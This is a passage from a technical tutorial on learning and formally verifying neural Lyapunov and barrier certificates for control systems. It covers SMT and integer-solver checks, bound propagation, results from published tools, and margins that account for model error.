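Computing the integral for every sample would require long simulations. Li and colleagues simulate for a short time T, as little as 0.01 seconds, and use the current network for the rest:

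W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^T ‖x(t)‖² dt + artanh W(x(T))).

The cart-pole's region of attraction fills less than 1 per cent of the training box, so nearly all random samples fall outside it. Training therefore uses gradient search to find one batch of states inside the current estimate of the region and another where V is close to 1. The box also grows during training to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit. A second stage then removes counterexamples, with a penalty that limits how far the level sets move.

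Both stages are necessary. On the cart-pole, the first stage alone produced controllers whose simulated trajectories all converged, but none of the certificates passed verification, whereas every run passed with both stages. The certified volume was 306, about 330 times that of the best earlier method. Part of this gain comes from the growing box, because the earlier method's published cart-pole box has a volume of 16.

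The evidence weakens as the dimension rises. Verifying one cart-pole certificate took 21 hours. For three systems with six variables, Li and colleagues report only that gradient search found no violations, although for a quadrotor they also proved that a smaller set is invariant, which took 58 hours. For the 12-variable drone, the evidence is that all of a million simulated trajectories converged.

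Enlarging the region also makes the certificate more dependent on the model. In the running example, this training expands the certified set towards |x| < 1, the limit for the learned model, but no admissible input can hold the true system above 0.7.

### Language models as proposers

A candidate certificate can also come from a language model. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables, 68 of which also need a controller. The language model receives the equations, the starting set, the unsafe set and, if there is one, a similar problem it has already solved. It returns a formula for the barrier function and, if needed, one for the controller. A program tests the formulas at 5,000 sampled states and sends those that pass to a satisfiability solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, the model receives it and revises the formula.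 The model gets up to five rounds, each with one new proposal and up to four revisions.

With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and GPT-4o solved 17. With the full procedure, Claude solved 90 and GPT-4o solved 46. Claude's first proposal in the full procedure was correct for 49 problems, so most of its improvement came from later attempts. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

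A sound check by the solver won't accept a wrong proposal. Some solvers can't handle functions such as the sine, so the program sometimes substitutes a Taylor polynomial. A proof about the polynomial applies to the original function only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

Short formulas are easier to check than networks, but they may not be expressive enough for harder systems. In one published example, the state shrinks a hundredfold at every step, and a circle is a valid barrier. Another has four state variables and four unlimited inputs, so the controller can steer each variable directly. The hard cases for barrier functions are systems whose inputs are too few or too weak to do this.

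## Checking a certificate with logic and integer solvers

The training loop ends when a solver proves that no state in the region violates the certificate's conditions. To pose the question, the engineer negates the conditions. For a Lyapunov function on a region X, the solver looks for a state x ≠ 0 in X with

V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·φ(x, π(x)) ≥ 0.

If the answer is "unsatisfiable", no such state exists, and V is valid for the learned model on X.

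Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, did the same for a barrier function B that is positive on the unsafe set and at most zero on the starting set. Their solver looks for a state where

- x is a starting state and B(x) > 0, or
- x is unsafe and B(x) ≤ 0, or
- B(x) = 0 and dB/dt > 0.

An answer of "unsatisfiable" proves only what the formula expresses. The x³ example from the first section, with its sign reversed, passes this check because the formula's last line allows dB/dt to be zero on the boundary.

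### What each answer means

Z3, a widely used SMT solver, decides polynomial formulas exactly, so both its proofs and its counterexamples are genuine, but it can't handle sines, exponentials or tanh. dReal, another SMT solver, handles these functions but works to a precision δ that the user sets. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the result is still a proof. If it returns "δ-satisfiable", the result means only that some state satisfies the formula after every inequality has been loosened by δ, and that state may be a real violation or a false alarm. A false alarm does little harm during training, but in a final check it leaves the certificate undecided.

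dReal keeps an interval for each variable, which together form a box, and uses the constraints to shrink it. If x lies between 0 and 1, y lies between 0 and 0.2, and the formula requires x + y = 1, then x must be at least 0.8. This step is called interval constraint propagation. When no constraint shrinks the box further, dReal cuts it in half and continues with each half. It discards a box once interval arithmetic shows that no state inside can satisfy the formula. If it discards every box, the formula is unsatisfiable. If a box survives until it is smaller than the precision, dReal returns it as δ-satisfiable.

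### The exclusion ball

With the learned model under u = −2x, and ignoring the input limit, the closed loop is φ(x) = −x. For V = x²/2, the solver must show that dV/dt = xφ(x) is negative. When x is between 0.5 and 1, φ(x) is between −1 and −0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated, so its upper bound on the product is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. Because this bound is negative, the check succeeds on the whole interval at once.

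For x between −η and η, φ(x) covers the same range, so the largest product of values from the two ranges is +η². This bound shrinks with η but never becomes negative, so no amount of splitting succeeds. Even splitting exactly at zero only lowers the bound to 0. The unstable system dx/dt = x gives the same +η², so we can't use these bounds to distinguish a stable target from an unstable one.

Simplifying xφ(x) to −x² before calling dReal would not help much. dReal loosens the violation condition −x² ≥ 0 by δ to −x² ≥ −δ, which holds whenever |x| ≤ √δ. With δ = 10⁻⁴, dReal may return any state within 0.01 of the target.

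Engineers therefore exclude a small ball around the target from the check. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), a new version of the FOSSIL tool, provides a ready-made region for this, a ball with a smaller ball removed from its centre. Only Lyapunov checks with dReal need this exclusion, since Z3 can prove exactly that −x² is negative for every x ≠ 0.

The behavior inside the ball is still unproven. One option is to prove only the weaker claim from the first section, that trajectories reach a small set around the target and stay there. That set can be the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball. A trajectory may enter the ball and leave it again, but it can't leave this sublevel set, because V decreases everywhere outside the ball. The sublevel set can be much larger than the ball. For V = x₁² + 100x₂² and a ball of radius 0.01, it is the ellipse V ≤ 0.01, which extends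 to 0.1 along the x₁ axis.

In discrete time, Li and colleagues make a similar claim by loosening the inequality instead of removing a ball. Their example code requires the next value of V to be below 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. Repeated steps then bring V down to about 10⁻⁵, but the condition doesn't guarantee any further decrease.

The other option is a separate proof inside the ball, based on the linearised system. Hu and colleagues write the closed loop near the target as dx/dt = Ax + r(x), where A contains the slopes at the target and the remainder r shrinks quadratically. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, some quadratic function xᵀPx decreases along dx/dt = Ax. Along the full closed loop,

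d(xᵀPx)/dt ≤ −(λ − K‖x‖)‖x‖²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of −(AᵀP + PA) and K comes from a bound on the second derivatives. The quadratic therefore decreases wherever 0 < ‖x‖ < λ/K. If one of its sublevel sets contains the exclusion ball and lies within that radius, every trajectory that reaches the ball converges to the target. For a simulated Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, they used a ball of radius 0.1 and calculated that anything below 0.83 would do. For a simulated magnetic levitation system, the values were 0.04 and 0.062.

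These calculations are not a proof, because Hu and colleagues estimate K from second derivatives sampled inside the ball. Sampling can miss the maximum, and the sublevel set extends beyond the ball. Interval arithmetic could bound the second derivatives over the whole sublevel set, since the model is an explicit formula.

The local argument also needs the true system's linearisation, but a fitted model gives only its own. Suppose the learned closed loop is dx/dt = −x and the true one is dx/dt = −x + 0.02 sin(100x). The model error never exceeds 0.02, and x²/2 decreases along the true system everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.1, so the weaker claim holds. But the true slope at zero is +1 instead of −1, so the target is unstable, and the state settles at 0.019 or −0.019. To rule this out, the engineer needs a bound on the error in the slope and must also know that the target is an equilibrium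 of the true system. In the running example it isn't, because under u = −2x the true system settles at 0.25. Hu and colleagues avoid both problems when their data are noise-free and their dictionary is complete, because they then recover the true equations.

### What the early tools could check

Peruffo and colleagues reported that checking took a total of 0.17 seconds over a full run for a system with four state variables, 1.3 seconds with six and 74.6 seconds with eight. The systems with four or more variables were all linear, and their networks had two units with no nonlinearity, so each certificate was an affine function with a flat boundary. On the nonlinear systems, which had two or three variables, checking took at most 16 seconds.

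They also gave Z3 five polynomial barrier functions that sum-of-squares software had produced. Z3 verified one, refuted one and ran out of time on three. Sum-of-squares software works with rounded numbers, so its output is not automatically a proof. It also tends to return coefficients of very different sizes with many decimal digits, which slow SMT solvers down.

Fossil 2.0 added controllers, discrete time and more kinds of certificate, such as proofs that a system reaches a goal while avoiding an unsafe set. Of its 17 main benchmarks, 16 have two or three state variables. The other has eight and again uses an affine certificate. Seven of ten runs on it succeeded, taking 124 seconds on average, with about three quarters of that time spent in the solver. Checking can take most of the time even for small systems. For one with three states and three inputs, training averaged 0.03 seconds and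 the whole run averaged 42 seconds.

### ReLU networks as integer programs

The four inequalities that Wei and Liu used to encode a ReLU unit in a dynamics model also work for a certificate. In discrete time, suppose that V, the controller and the learned model are all ReLU networks. A mixed-integer solver can then maximise

V(φ(x, π(x))) − (1 − κ)V(x)

over all states in a box. If the maximum is zero or less, V satisfies the decrease condition throughout the box. Otherwise the solver returns the worst violation, which is often more useful for retraining than an arbitrary one. The condition allows equality at the target, so in exact arithmetic it needs no exclusion ball. Real solvers round, which matters for what the finished certificate guarantees.

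V appears twice in the formula, so each of its units needs two integer variables. With 32 units in V and 16 in the controller, the program has 80 integer variables. A learned model with two layers of 64 units adds 128 more, each of which can double the solver's work. Li and colleagues say that such encodings are limited to fairly shallow networks and that the solvers make little use of graphics processors.

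### Where a ReLU barrier has no gradient

In continuous time, the barrier condition contains ∇h. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides. Inside each region h is linear and its gradient constant, but where regions meet h has a kink and no gradient. Kinks fill no volume, so random samples almost never land on one. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which they decide whether the system is safe. The barrier function is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose safe set is a diamond, and the dynamics are

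dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u. On each side of the diamond, u has a non-zero coefficient in dh/dt, so some input satisfies the condition there. At the top corner (0, 1), the gradient on the right requires u ≤ −5 and the gradient on the left requires u ≥ 5. No input does both, and x₂ rises at speed 5 whatever the controller does, so the state leaves through the corner.

Their exact condition at a kink requires an input that moves the state into one of the adjoining regions, or along its edge, without reducing h there. At the corner, u = −5 would satisfy the condition computed with the gradient on the right, but it moves the state left, where h decreases.

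Checking whether some admissible input works also avoids wrongly rejecting a barrier function because of one bad controller. For a simulated aircraft avoiding an obstacle, dReal rejected a barrier function when a fixed controller chose the input. At the state dReal returned, that controller gave dh/dt = −1.30, but an input of zero would have given +0.0095.

### Enumerating the regions

The invariance condition matters only where h = 0, so an exact checker can list the regions that this boundary crosses and test each one. Zhang and colleagues cover the state space with small boxes, use bounds to find those that may contain the boundary, and run linear programs to find the regions inside them. They then solve an optimisation problem for each region and each intersection of regions. On a polynomial system with two state variables, dReal checked a barrier function with 32 units in 1.3 seconds.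 With 64 units, dReal didn't finish in three hours, while the exact method took 2 seconds.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, find one boundary region on a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then move to its neighbours by switching one ReLU unit at a time. They try cheap tests first, such as whether zero input is enough, and solve the full problem only if these fail. They also add a training term that favours similar patterns of active units along the boundary. For a spacecraft model, this cut the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627 while covering the same share of the safe region. Their timings for checking are:

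| System | State variables | Layers × units | 2023 method | SEEV | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial benchmark | 2 | 2 × 256 | 315 s | 2.5 s | over 3 hours |
| Aircraft and obstacle | 3 | 1 × 128 | 207 s | 20.6 s | over 3 hours |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 × 8 | 299 s | 60 s | not applicable |
| High-order benchmark | 8 | 4 × 16 | over 3 hours | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

The spacecraft's equations are linear, which makes each region much easier to check. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports much longer times for a nonlinear system with six variables, where checking a network with two layers of 12 units took 8.6 hours.

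Their method applies to systems without a free input, where the kinks need no separate treatment. Because the velocity f(x) is continuous, it is enough to test w·f(x) ≥ 0 on each region's part of the boundary, including the edges, where w is the gradient of h in that region. If n regions meet at a point, this takes at most n tests instead of up to 2ⁿ − 1 for all their combinations. These tests are not enough when the input is free, because each region can pass with a different input, as the sides of the diamond do.

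Ren and colleagues first search each region for a state with w·f(x) < 0, which would refute the certificate. If they find none and the system is nonlinear, they use dReal to look for a proof. Of 24 trained barrier functions, they verified 17 and refuted seven. The 2023 method verified five and was inconclusive or ran out of memory on the others.

### A learned network inside the formula

All three exact ReLU methods assume known equations of motion. An advantage of replacing these with a learned ReLU network φ is that w·φ(x) is linear wherever h and φ both are, so a linear program can check each piece exactly. But the kinks of φ cut the boundary regions of h into smaller pieces, and a large dynamics network can create far more pieces than the certificate does.

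Interval solvers have a different problem. A trained network often computes a simple function as a sum of large terms that nearly cancel. Suppose it computes −x as 10x − 11x. On an interval from a to b, with a > 0, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 10b − 11a, which is negative only if b < 1.1a. To prove that the function is negative from 0.5 to 1, the solver can check −x in one piece, but it must split the interval into eight pieces for 10x − 11x. If each of six state variables needs the same splitting, the solver has to check 262,144 boxes.

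The type of model therefore matters as much as the number of state variables. A dictionary model keeps the formula short. Hu and colleagues' Lorenz model has three state variables and a dictionary of six functions, and dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions for it outside the exclusion ball, with 80 tanh units in both V and the controller. An SMT solver is a good choice for systems of this size. Z3 is preferable if every function in the formula is polynomial and the engineer needs a definite refutation as well as a proof. Region enumeration suits a small ReLU barrier function with linear dynamics, even in six or eight dimensions. None of these methods is likely to finish if the formula includes a large dynamics network.

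## Checking a certificate by bound propagation

Bound propagation works better on large networks than solving the formula exactly because it only computes a lower bound on the formula's value over a box of states. If this bound is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the verifier splits the box into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter. Li and colleagues' tutorial explains how the program α,β-CROWN does this for control problems.

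### One graph for model, controller and certificate

The engineer writes the whole condition as a computation graph, a chain of elementary steps such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs. For the discrete-time Lyapunov condition, the graph takes a state x, computes the input π(x) and the next state φ(x, π(x)), evaluates V at both states, and returns

F(x) = (1 − κ)V(x) − V(φ(x, π(x))).

The verifier has to show that F is not negative. If the learned model is a neural network, the graph just has more steps.

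The simplest way to bound a graph is to pass intervals through it, but this ignores the relationship between quantities that depend on the same x. For example, F(x) = ReLU(x) − x has a minimum of 0 for x between −1 and 1. Intervals give a lower bound of −1, because they subtract the largest value of x, which is 1, from the smallest value of ReLU(x), which is 0.

α,β-CROWN instead encloses each nonlinear step between two linear functions. If the value s entering a ReLU lies between L < 0 and M > 0, then

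as ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ M(s − L)/(M − L), for any slope a from 0 to 1.

In the example s is x itself, so F(x) ≥ ax − x = (a − 1)x. With a = 1 the lower bound is 0, which is exact. With a = 0 it is −1, which is no better than the interval result. The program can adjust these slopes, the α in its name, to tighten the final bound. Linear steps need no approximation, so 10x − 11x, which an interval solver had to split into eight pieces, simplifies directly to −x.

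### Passing the bounds backwards

For a deeper graph, the verifier starts at the output and replaces one step at a time with its linear bound until only x is left. To get an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper bound of any step with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of any step with a negative one.

In the running example, the controller u = −2x, cut off at ±1, is a small ReLU network:

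u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1).

The learned closed loop is then φ(x) = x + 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1). To prove that the state moves inward from every point between 0.2 and 0.9, the verifier needs a negative upper bound on φ over that interval.

- The value 2x + 1 lies between 1.4 and 2.8. It is always positive, so the first ReLU equals 2x + 1.
- The value 2x − 1 lies between −0.6 and 0.8, so the second ReLU is at most 0.8(2x − 1 + 0.6)/1.4, which is 1.143x − 0.229.

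Substituting both bounds gives φ(x) ≤ 0.143x − 0.229. The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.9, where it is −0.1, which is also the exact maximum of φ. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 0.9 + 1 − 1.4 + 0.8 = 1.3, which is too loose to show that φ is negative.

The result applies only to the learned model. At x = 0.9 the true system moves outward at 0.2 under the same controller.

The verifier also needs the range of the value entering each nonlinear step, such as −0.6 to 0.8 above. It can find each range by applying the same procedure to the part of the graph before that step. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

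### Gradients and products

In continuous time the condition contains ∇V, so the program extends the graph with the steps of the chain rule. For a network with one hidden layer, V(x) = w·tanh(Wx + b), the gradient is

∇V(x) = Wᵀ[w ⊙ (1 − tanh²(Wx + b))],

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The function 1 − tanh² is one more nonlinear step to enclose between two lines. For a ReLU the derivative is 0 or 1, and the program has to allow for both wherever the unit's sign is uncertain.

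The condition also multiplies ∇V by the velocity, and a product of two varying quantities isn't linear. Suppose p lies between p₁ and p₂, and q between q₁ and q₂. Then (p − p₁)(q₂ − q) and (p₂ − p)(q − q₁) are both non-negative, and expanding them gives two upper bounds:

pq ≤ q₂p + p₁q − p₁q₂,
pq ≤ q₁p + p₂q − p₂q₁.

Two lower bounds follow in the same way, and the four bounds together are called McCormick envelopes. Any weighted average of the two upper bounds is also an upper bound.

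The true maximum of x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1 is 0.25. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, and averaging the two McCormick upper bounds gives 0.5. If the verifier splits the interval at 0.5, one of the two McCormick bounds is exactly 0.25 on each half.

Even with McCormick envelopes, the check still needs an exclusion ball. For x·(−x) on [−η, η], the average of the two upper bounds is η², the same as the interval bound.

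### Branch and bound

Cutting boxes until the bounds are tight enough is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unproven boxes. It takes a batch from the list, bounds F on each box, discards those where the bound proves the condition, cuts the others in two, and returns the halves to the list. The condition is proved everywhere once the list is empty. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

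The choice of cut affects how many boxes the verifier needs. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side, but it usually works better to cut the side with the largest product of |aᵢ| and length, where aᵢ is the slope of the linear bound a·x + b along that side. For ReLU networks, cutting also helps because more units have a known sign in a smaller box, and these units need no approximation. The program can split on the sign of a unit instead of cutting the box. The β in its name refers to the multipliers for these sign constraints.

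Before splitting the box, α,β-CROWN searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then tries to verify the whole box in a single bound-propagation pass. It keeps searching for counterexamples as it splits the box into smaller ones. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

### Conditions on a sublevel set

The verifier accepts only boxes, but a Lyapunov function usually has to decrease just on a sublevel set, whose boundary is curved. Requiring a decrease on the whole box would rule out many valid certificates. In the running example, it would rule out every certificate on a box that extends beyond |x| = 1.

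The solution is to rewrite "if V(x) < ρ, then V decreases" as "V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases". In discrete time, with x⁺ = φ(x, π(x)) and B the box, the full condition is

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B], for every x in B.

A small box passes as soon as the bounds prove either side of the "or" throughout it. With V = x² and ρ = 0.81 in the running example, neither side holds throughout the interval from 0.8 to 1.1, because V is below ρ at 0.8 and the state moves outward at 1.1. Cutting the interval at 0.95 is enough, since V decreases everywhere on the left piece and exceeds ρ everywhere on the right.

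Because the condition keeps x⁺ in B, the certified set can touch the sides of the box. For V = x₁² + 100x₂² and sides from −1 to 1, ρ can then be 25 instead of less than 1. If V decreases throughout this larger set and no step from it leaves the box, the certified set would fill about half of the box instead of less than 8 per cent.

The continuous-time version uses two thresholds, c₁ < c₂, and checks two conditions:

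- For every x in B: dV/dt ≤ −κV(x), or V(x) > c₂, or V(x) < c₁.
- For every x on a side of B: the velocity does not point out of the box, or V(x) > c₂.

Each side is a box with one coordinate fixed, so the verifier can check the second condition in the same way as the first.

### The best input is at a corner

To check a control barrier function for a control-affine model, the verifier has to try only the corners of the input set. To see why, write d = ∇h·g, so that the input contributes d·u to dh/dt. Any u in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners v₁, …, v_k, with weights λᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1. Hence

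d·u = Σ λᵢ(d·vᵢ) ≤ max over i of d·vᵢ.

When the model is linear in u, no input does better than the best corner of the input range. This can fail for a nonlinear model such as dx/dt = x − 2u². With h = 1 − x², the best input at x = −0.9 is u = 0, in the middle of the range.

A box of m inputs has 2ᵐ corners, or 1,024 for ten inputs. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, avoid listing them. They pick each input's upper or lower limit according to the sign of its entry in d. In the running example with h = 1 − x², d is −2x, so the best input is −1 for positive x and +1 for negative x. With u = −1 and α = 1, the barrier condition on the learned model for positive x becomes

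−2x(x − 1) + 1 − x² = (1 − x)(1 + 3x) ≥ 0,

which holds up to x = 1.

### Results with known dynamics

The counterexample results in the earlier quadrotor comparison come from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024). Yang and colleagues say theirs are the first formal stability guarantees for a neural controller combined with a neural state estimator. The proof for the quadrotor took 8.9 hours.

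For barrier functions, the difficult part is bounding the product of the gradient and the velocity. Earlier verifiers reduced it to intervals, which lose the connection between the two. Hu and colleagues bound each gradient entry of a ReLU network by constants and each velocity entry by linear functions of the state. The resulting bound is piecewise linear in the state, so a standard network verifier can finish the check. In tests on several robot models, they verified a 20 per cent higher share of the boundary than the interval methods did, in less total time. But a certificate is proved only when the share reaches 100 per cent, because trajectories could leave through any unverified part of the boundary.

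Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend linear bounds to networks with smooth units such as tanh in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. The gradient of a deep network is a product of one matrix per layer, and they apply McCormick envelopes each time they multiply two of these matrices. They bound the velocity by a first-order Taylor expansion with a guaranteed remainder. If a neural network supplies the dynamics, ordinary bound propagation can replace the expansion.

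They also cut the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes, because the barrier condition usually depends on several variables at once. A linear function on a simplex reaches its minimum at a corner, so the final test on each simplex is quick. The reverse bounds can prove that a certificate is invalid.

They tested six systems. Four have no input, three with two state variables and one, an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, with three. The other two have inputs: a system with two state variables and a cart-pole with four. All the networks use tanh units, and the method verified all six:

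| Units in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Where both methods finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times as fast as the other method, on a consumer graphics card from 2016. Checking the largest network took about 16 times as long per region as checking the one in the row above it, but required fewer regions.

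The cart-pole result needs one more check because Vertovec and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, do not require the box to contain the whole set where h ≥ 0. They also set no condition on the sides of the box. Their cart-pole box limits the cart's speed to 3 metres per second and the pole's angle to 30 degrees, but the safe set restricts only the cart's position. If h is positive at the limits of speed or angle, a trajectory could leave the box there and reach unchecked states. Adding the Lyapunov version's condition on the sides would rule this out.

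*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the linear bounds in existing CROWN-based methods are too conservative for large problems. Its program, LightCROWN, computes tighter gradient bounds by using the known shape of activation functions such as tanh.

### A neural network as the dynamics

Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, used bound propagation on a learned model with random noise. Their closed loop is

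x at step k+1 = φ(x at step k) + v,

where φ is a neural network that includes the controller, and v is Gaussian noise with zero mean. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no certificate can rule out an unsafe state entirely. They prove a lower bound on the probability of staying safe instead.

Their barrier function B is non-negative everywhere, at most η on the starting set and at least 1 on the unsafe set. From any safe state, its expected value may rise by at most β in one step. Over N steps it therefore rises to at most η + βN, even if the process stops as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. Since B is at least 1 at unsafe states and never negative, the probability of reaching one can't exceed this expected value. Hence

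probability of staying safe for N steps ≥ 1 − (η + βN).

Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into regions and compute linear bounds on φ in each. Sum-of-squares programming then finds a polynomial B of degree four that works for every function between those bounds. These are some of their results, with the finest division tested for each network except the first, where a coarser one gives the same probability:

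| System | State variables | Layers × units | Regions | Probability of staying safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 120 | at least 0.995 | 5 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | at least 0.492 | 6.3 minutes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 × 128 | 3,840 | at least 0.331 | 3.8 hours |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | at least 0.384 | 6.7 hours |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | at least 0 | 2.9 hours |
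| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | at least 0.088 | 26 minutes |

A bound of 0 carries no information. The two-link pendulum's six variables include the sine and cosine of each angle, so only four of them are independent.

The probabilities in the table appear to cover a single time step. For the five-layer pendulum, β is 0.458 and the probability is 0.492, but the formula would give at most 0.084 with N = 2. Even for the one-layer pendulum, where β is 0.005, the guaranteed probability would drop to about 0.5 after 100 steps.

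Adding a controller that intervenes only in risky regions raised every bound below 0.95 in the table to at least 0.95. It also cut β to 10⁻⁶, so those bounds would fall by only 0.0001 over 100 steps.

All these probabilities apply to the model, not to the real system. With 480 regions, the method gives bounds of 0.995, 0.919, 0.788 and 0.124 for models of the same pendulum with one, two, three and five layers, respectively. Each bound is valid only for its own network. The noise term doesn't cover the model error unless someone shows that the error behaves like independent noise with zero mean. In the running example, the error is 0.2 − 0.1u, which is positive for every admissible input and so pushes the state in the same direction at every step.

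### Dimensions still out of reach

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose the bounds succeed only on boxes a sixteenth as wide as the region, and the verifier can process a million boxes a second. Checking the whole region then takes less than a second with four variables, 17 seconds with six, 72 minutes with eight and nine years with 12. Halving the width of the boxes multiplies the time for 12 variables by 4,096. Actual verifiers use large boxes where they can, so the time depends on how much of the region needs small ones.

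The published results fit this pattern. Systems with four state variables take from minutes to about a day. With six variables, the quadrotor's stability proof is complete but uses a quadratic V, while the neural certificates from Li and colleagues' two-stage method are not fully verified. Complete proofs with eight or nine variables exist for easier cases, such as barrier functions with small networks or no free input. In 2026, this kind of proof was still not feasible for a drone with 12 state variables, enough to describe its full motion in space.

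These limits apply to systems with known equations. A neural dynamics model loosens the bounds, and if the verifier represents the model error with extra disturbance variables, each variable adds a dimension to the boxes.

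## Robust conditions that allow for model error

A proof about the learned model φ applies to the true system f only if the certificate's inequality holds with a margin at least as large as the effect of the model error.

### The Lyapunov margin in continuous time

Suppose the gap between f and φ is at most ε(x) at every state of the region, under the input that the controller applies there. As the first section showed, the error then changes dV/dt by at most ‖∇V(x)‖ε(x), so V decreases along the true system wherever

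∇V(x)·φ(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)‖ε(x) < 0.

If ε is a constant, this condition fails close to the target. For a quadratic V, the decrease along the model shrinks with the square of the distance to the target, but the margin shrinks only in proportion to the distance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) therefore requires the inequality only outside a ball of radius μ around the target. The certificate then proves that trajectories reach the smallest sublevel set of V containing the ball, and stay in it. Shrinking μ takes a more accurate model or a different controller, unlike a solver's exclusion ball, which a better solver can make smaller.

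Convergence to the target itself is still provable if the model error is zero there. If the drift in the running example were exact and only the gain uncertain, the error under u = −2x would be at most 0.2|x|, and V would fall to zero. Wei and colleagues describe this case, which requires the target to be a rest state of both the model and the true system, a condition that noisy data can hardly establish exactly.

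### The running example, solved

Let V = x²/2 and u = −2x, with u clipped to [−1, 1]. On the learned model, dV/dt is −x² for |x| ≤ 0.5 and |x|(|x| − 1) for |x| > 0.5. So dV/dt is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, and if the model were exact, every state with |x| < 1 would converge to 0.

The gradient of V has size |x|, and the model error is at most 0.2 + 0.1|u|. Adding the margin gives

- for |x| ≤ 0.5: dV/dt ≤ −x² + |x|(0.2 + 0.2|x|) = −0.8|x|(|x| − 0.25),
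- for |x| ≥ 0.5: dV/dt ≤ |x|(|x| − 1) + 0.3|x| = |x|(|x| − 0.7).

V therefore falls whenever |x| is between 0.25 and 0.7. For every system in the uncertainty set, a trajectory that starts with |x| < 0.7 converges to the interval |x| ≤ 0.25 and enters any wider interval in finite time.

Under this controller, the true system settles at 0.25, and it returns from 0.69 but diverges from 0.71, so neither limit, 0.25 or 0.7, can be improved. The true system also returns from any negative state above −1.1, but the uncertainty set contains its mirror image, dx/dt = x − 0.2 + 0.9u, whose limits are −0.25 and −0.7, and the engineer can't tell the two systems apart.

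Increasing k in the controller u = −kx shrinks the final interval, |x| ≤ 0.2/(0.9k − 1), whose bound is 0.057 for k = 5. The 0.7 does not change because it depends on the full input.

### The margin in discrete time

In discrete time, the true next state lies within ε of the predicted one. If K_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, the two values of V differ by at most K_V ε, so the robust condition is

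V(φ(x, π(x))) + K_V ε ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

The condition with the margin also fails at the target, where the right-hand side is zero. Without the margin, each step of the true system satisfies V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + K_V ε, and repeated steps bring V down towards K_V ε/κ.

If the running example is discretized with a time step of 0.1, the learned model is x⁺ = x + 0.1(x + u) and the error per step is at most 0.03. Near the target, u = −2x gives x⁺ = 0.9x. With V = |x|, K_V is 1 and κ is 0.1, so |x| ends up at about 0.3 or less. The result is worse with V = x²/2, because K_V is 0.7 on the region |x| ≤ 0.7 and the margin is therefore 0.021 at every state. Under the model, V decreases by 0.095x² per step, which exceeds the margin only for |x| > 0.47. A single Lipschitz constant for the whole region does not reflect the slope of V near the target, which is far below 0.7.

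### Two ways to treat a barrier function

For a barrier function, the engineer can demand the margin:

∇h(x)·φ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x) + ‖∇h(x)‖ε.

The true system then satisfies the ordinary condition dh/dt ≥ −αh, and the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant.

The alternative is to leave the margin out and accept a weaker guarantee. Let M bound the size of ∇h. The true system then satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh − Mε, which is the same as

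d(h + Mε/α)/dt ≥ −α(h + Mε/α).

This is the ordinary barrier condition for h + Mε/α, so the larger set h ≥ −Mε/α is forward invariant. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) considers disturbances that add to the input, and defines a set as input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set, which depends on the disturbance, is forward invariant. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also requires the larger set to equal the original set when the disturbance is zero.

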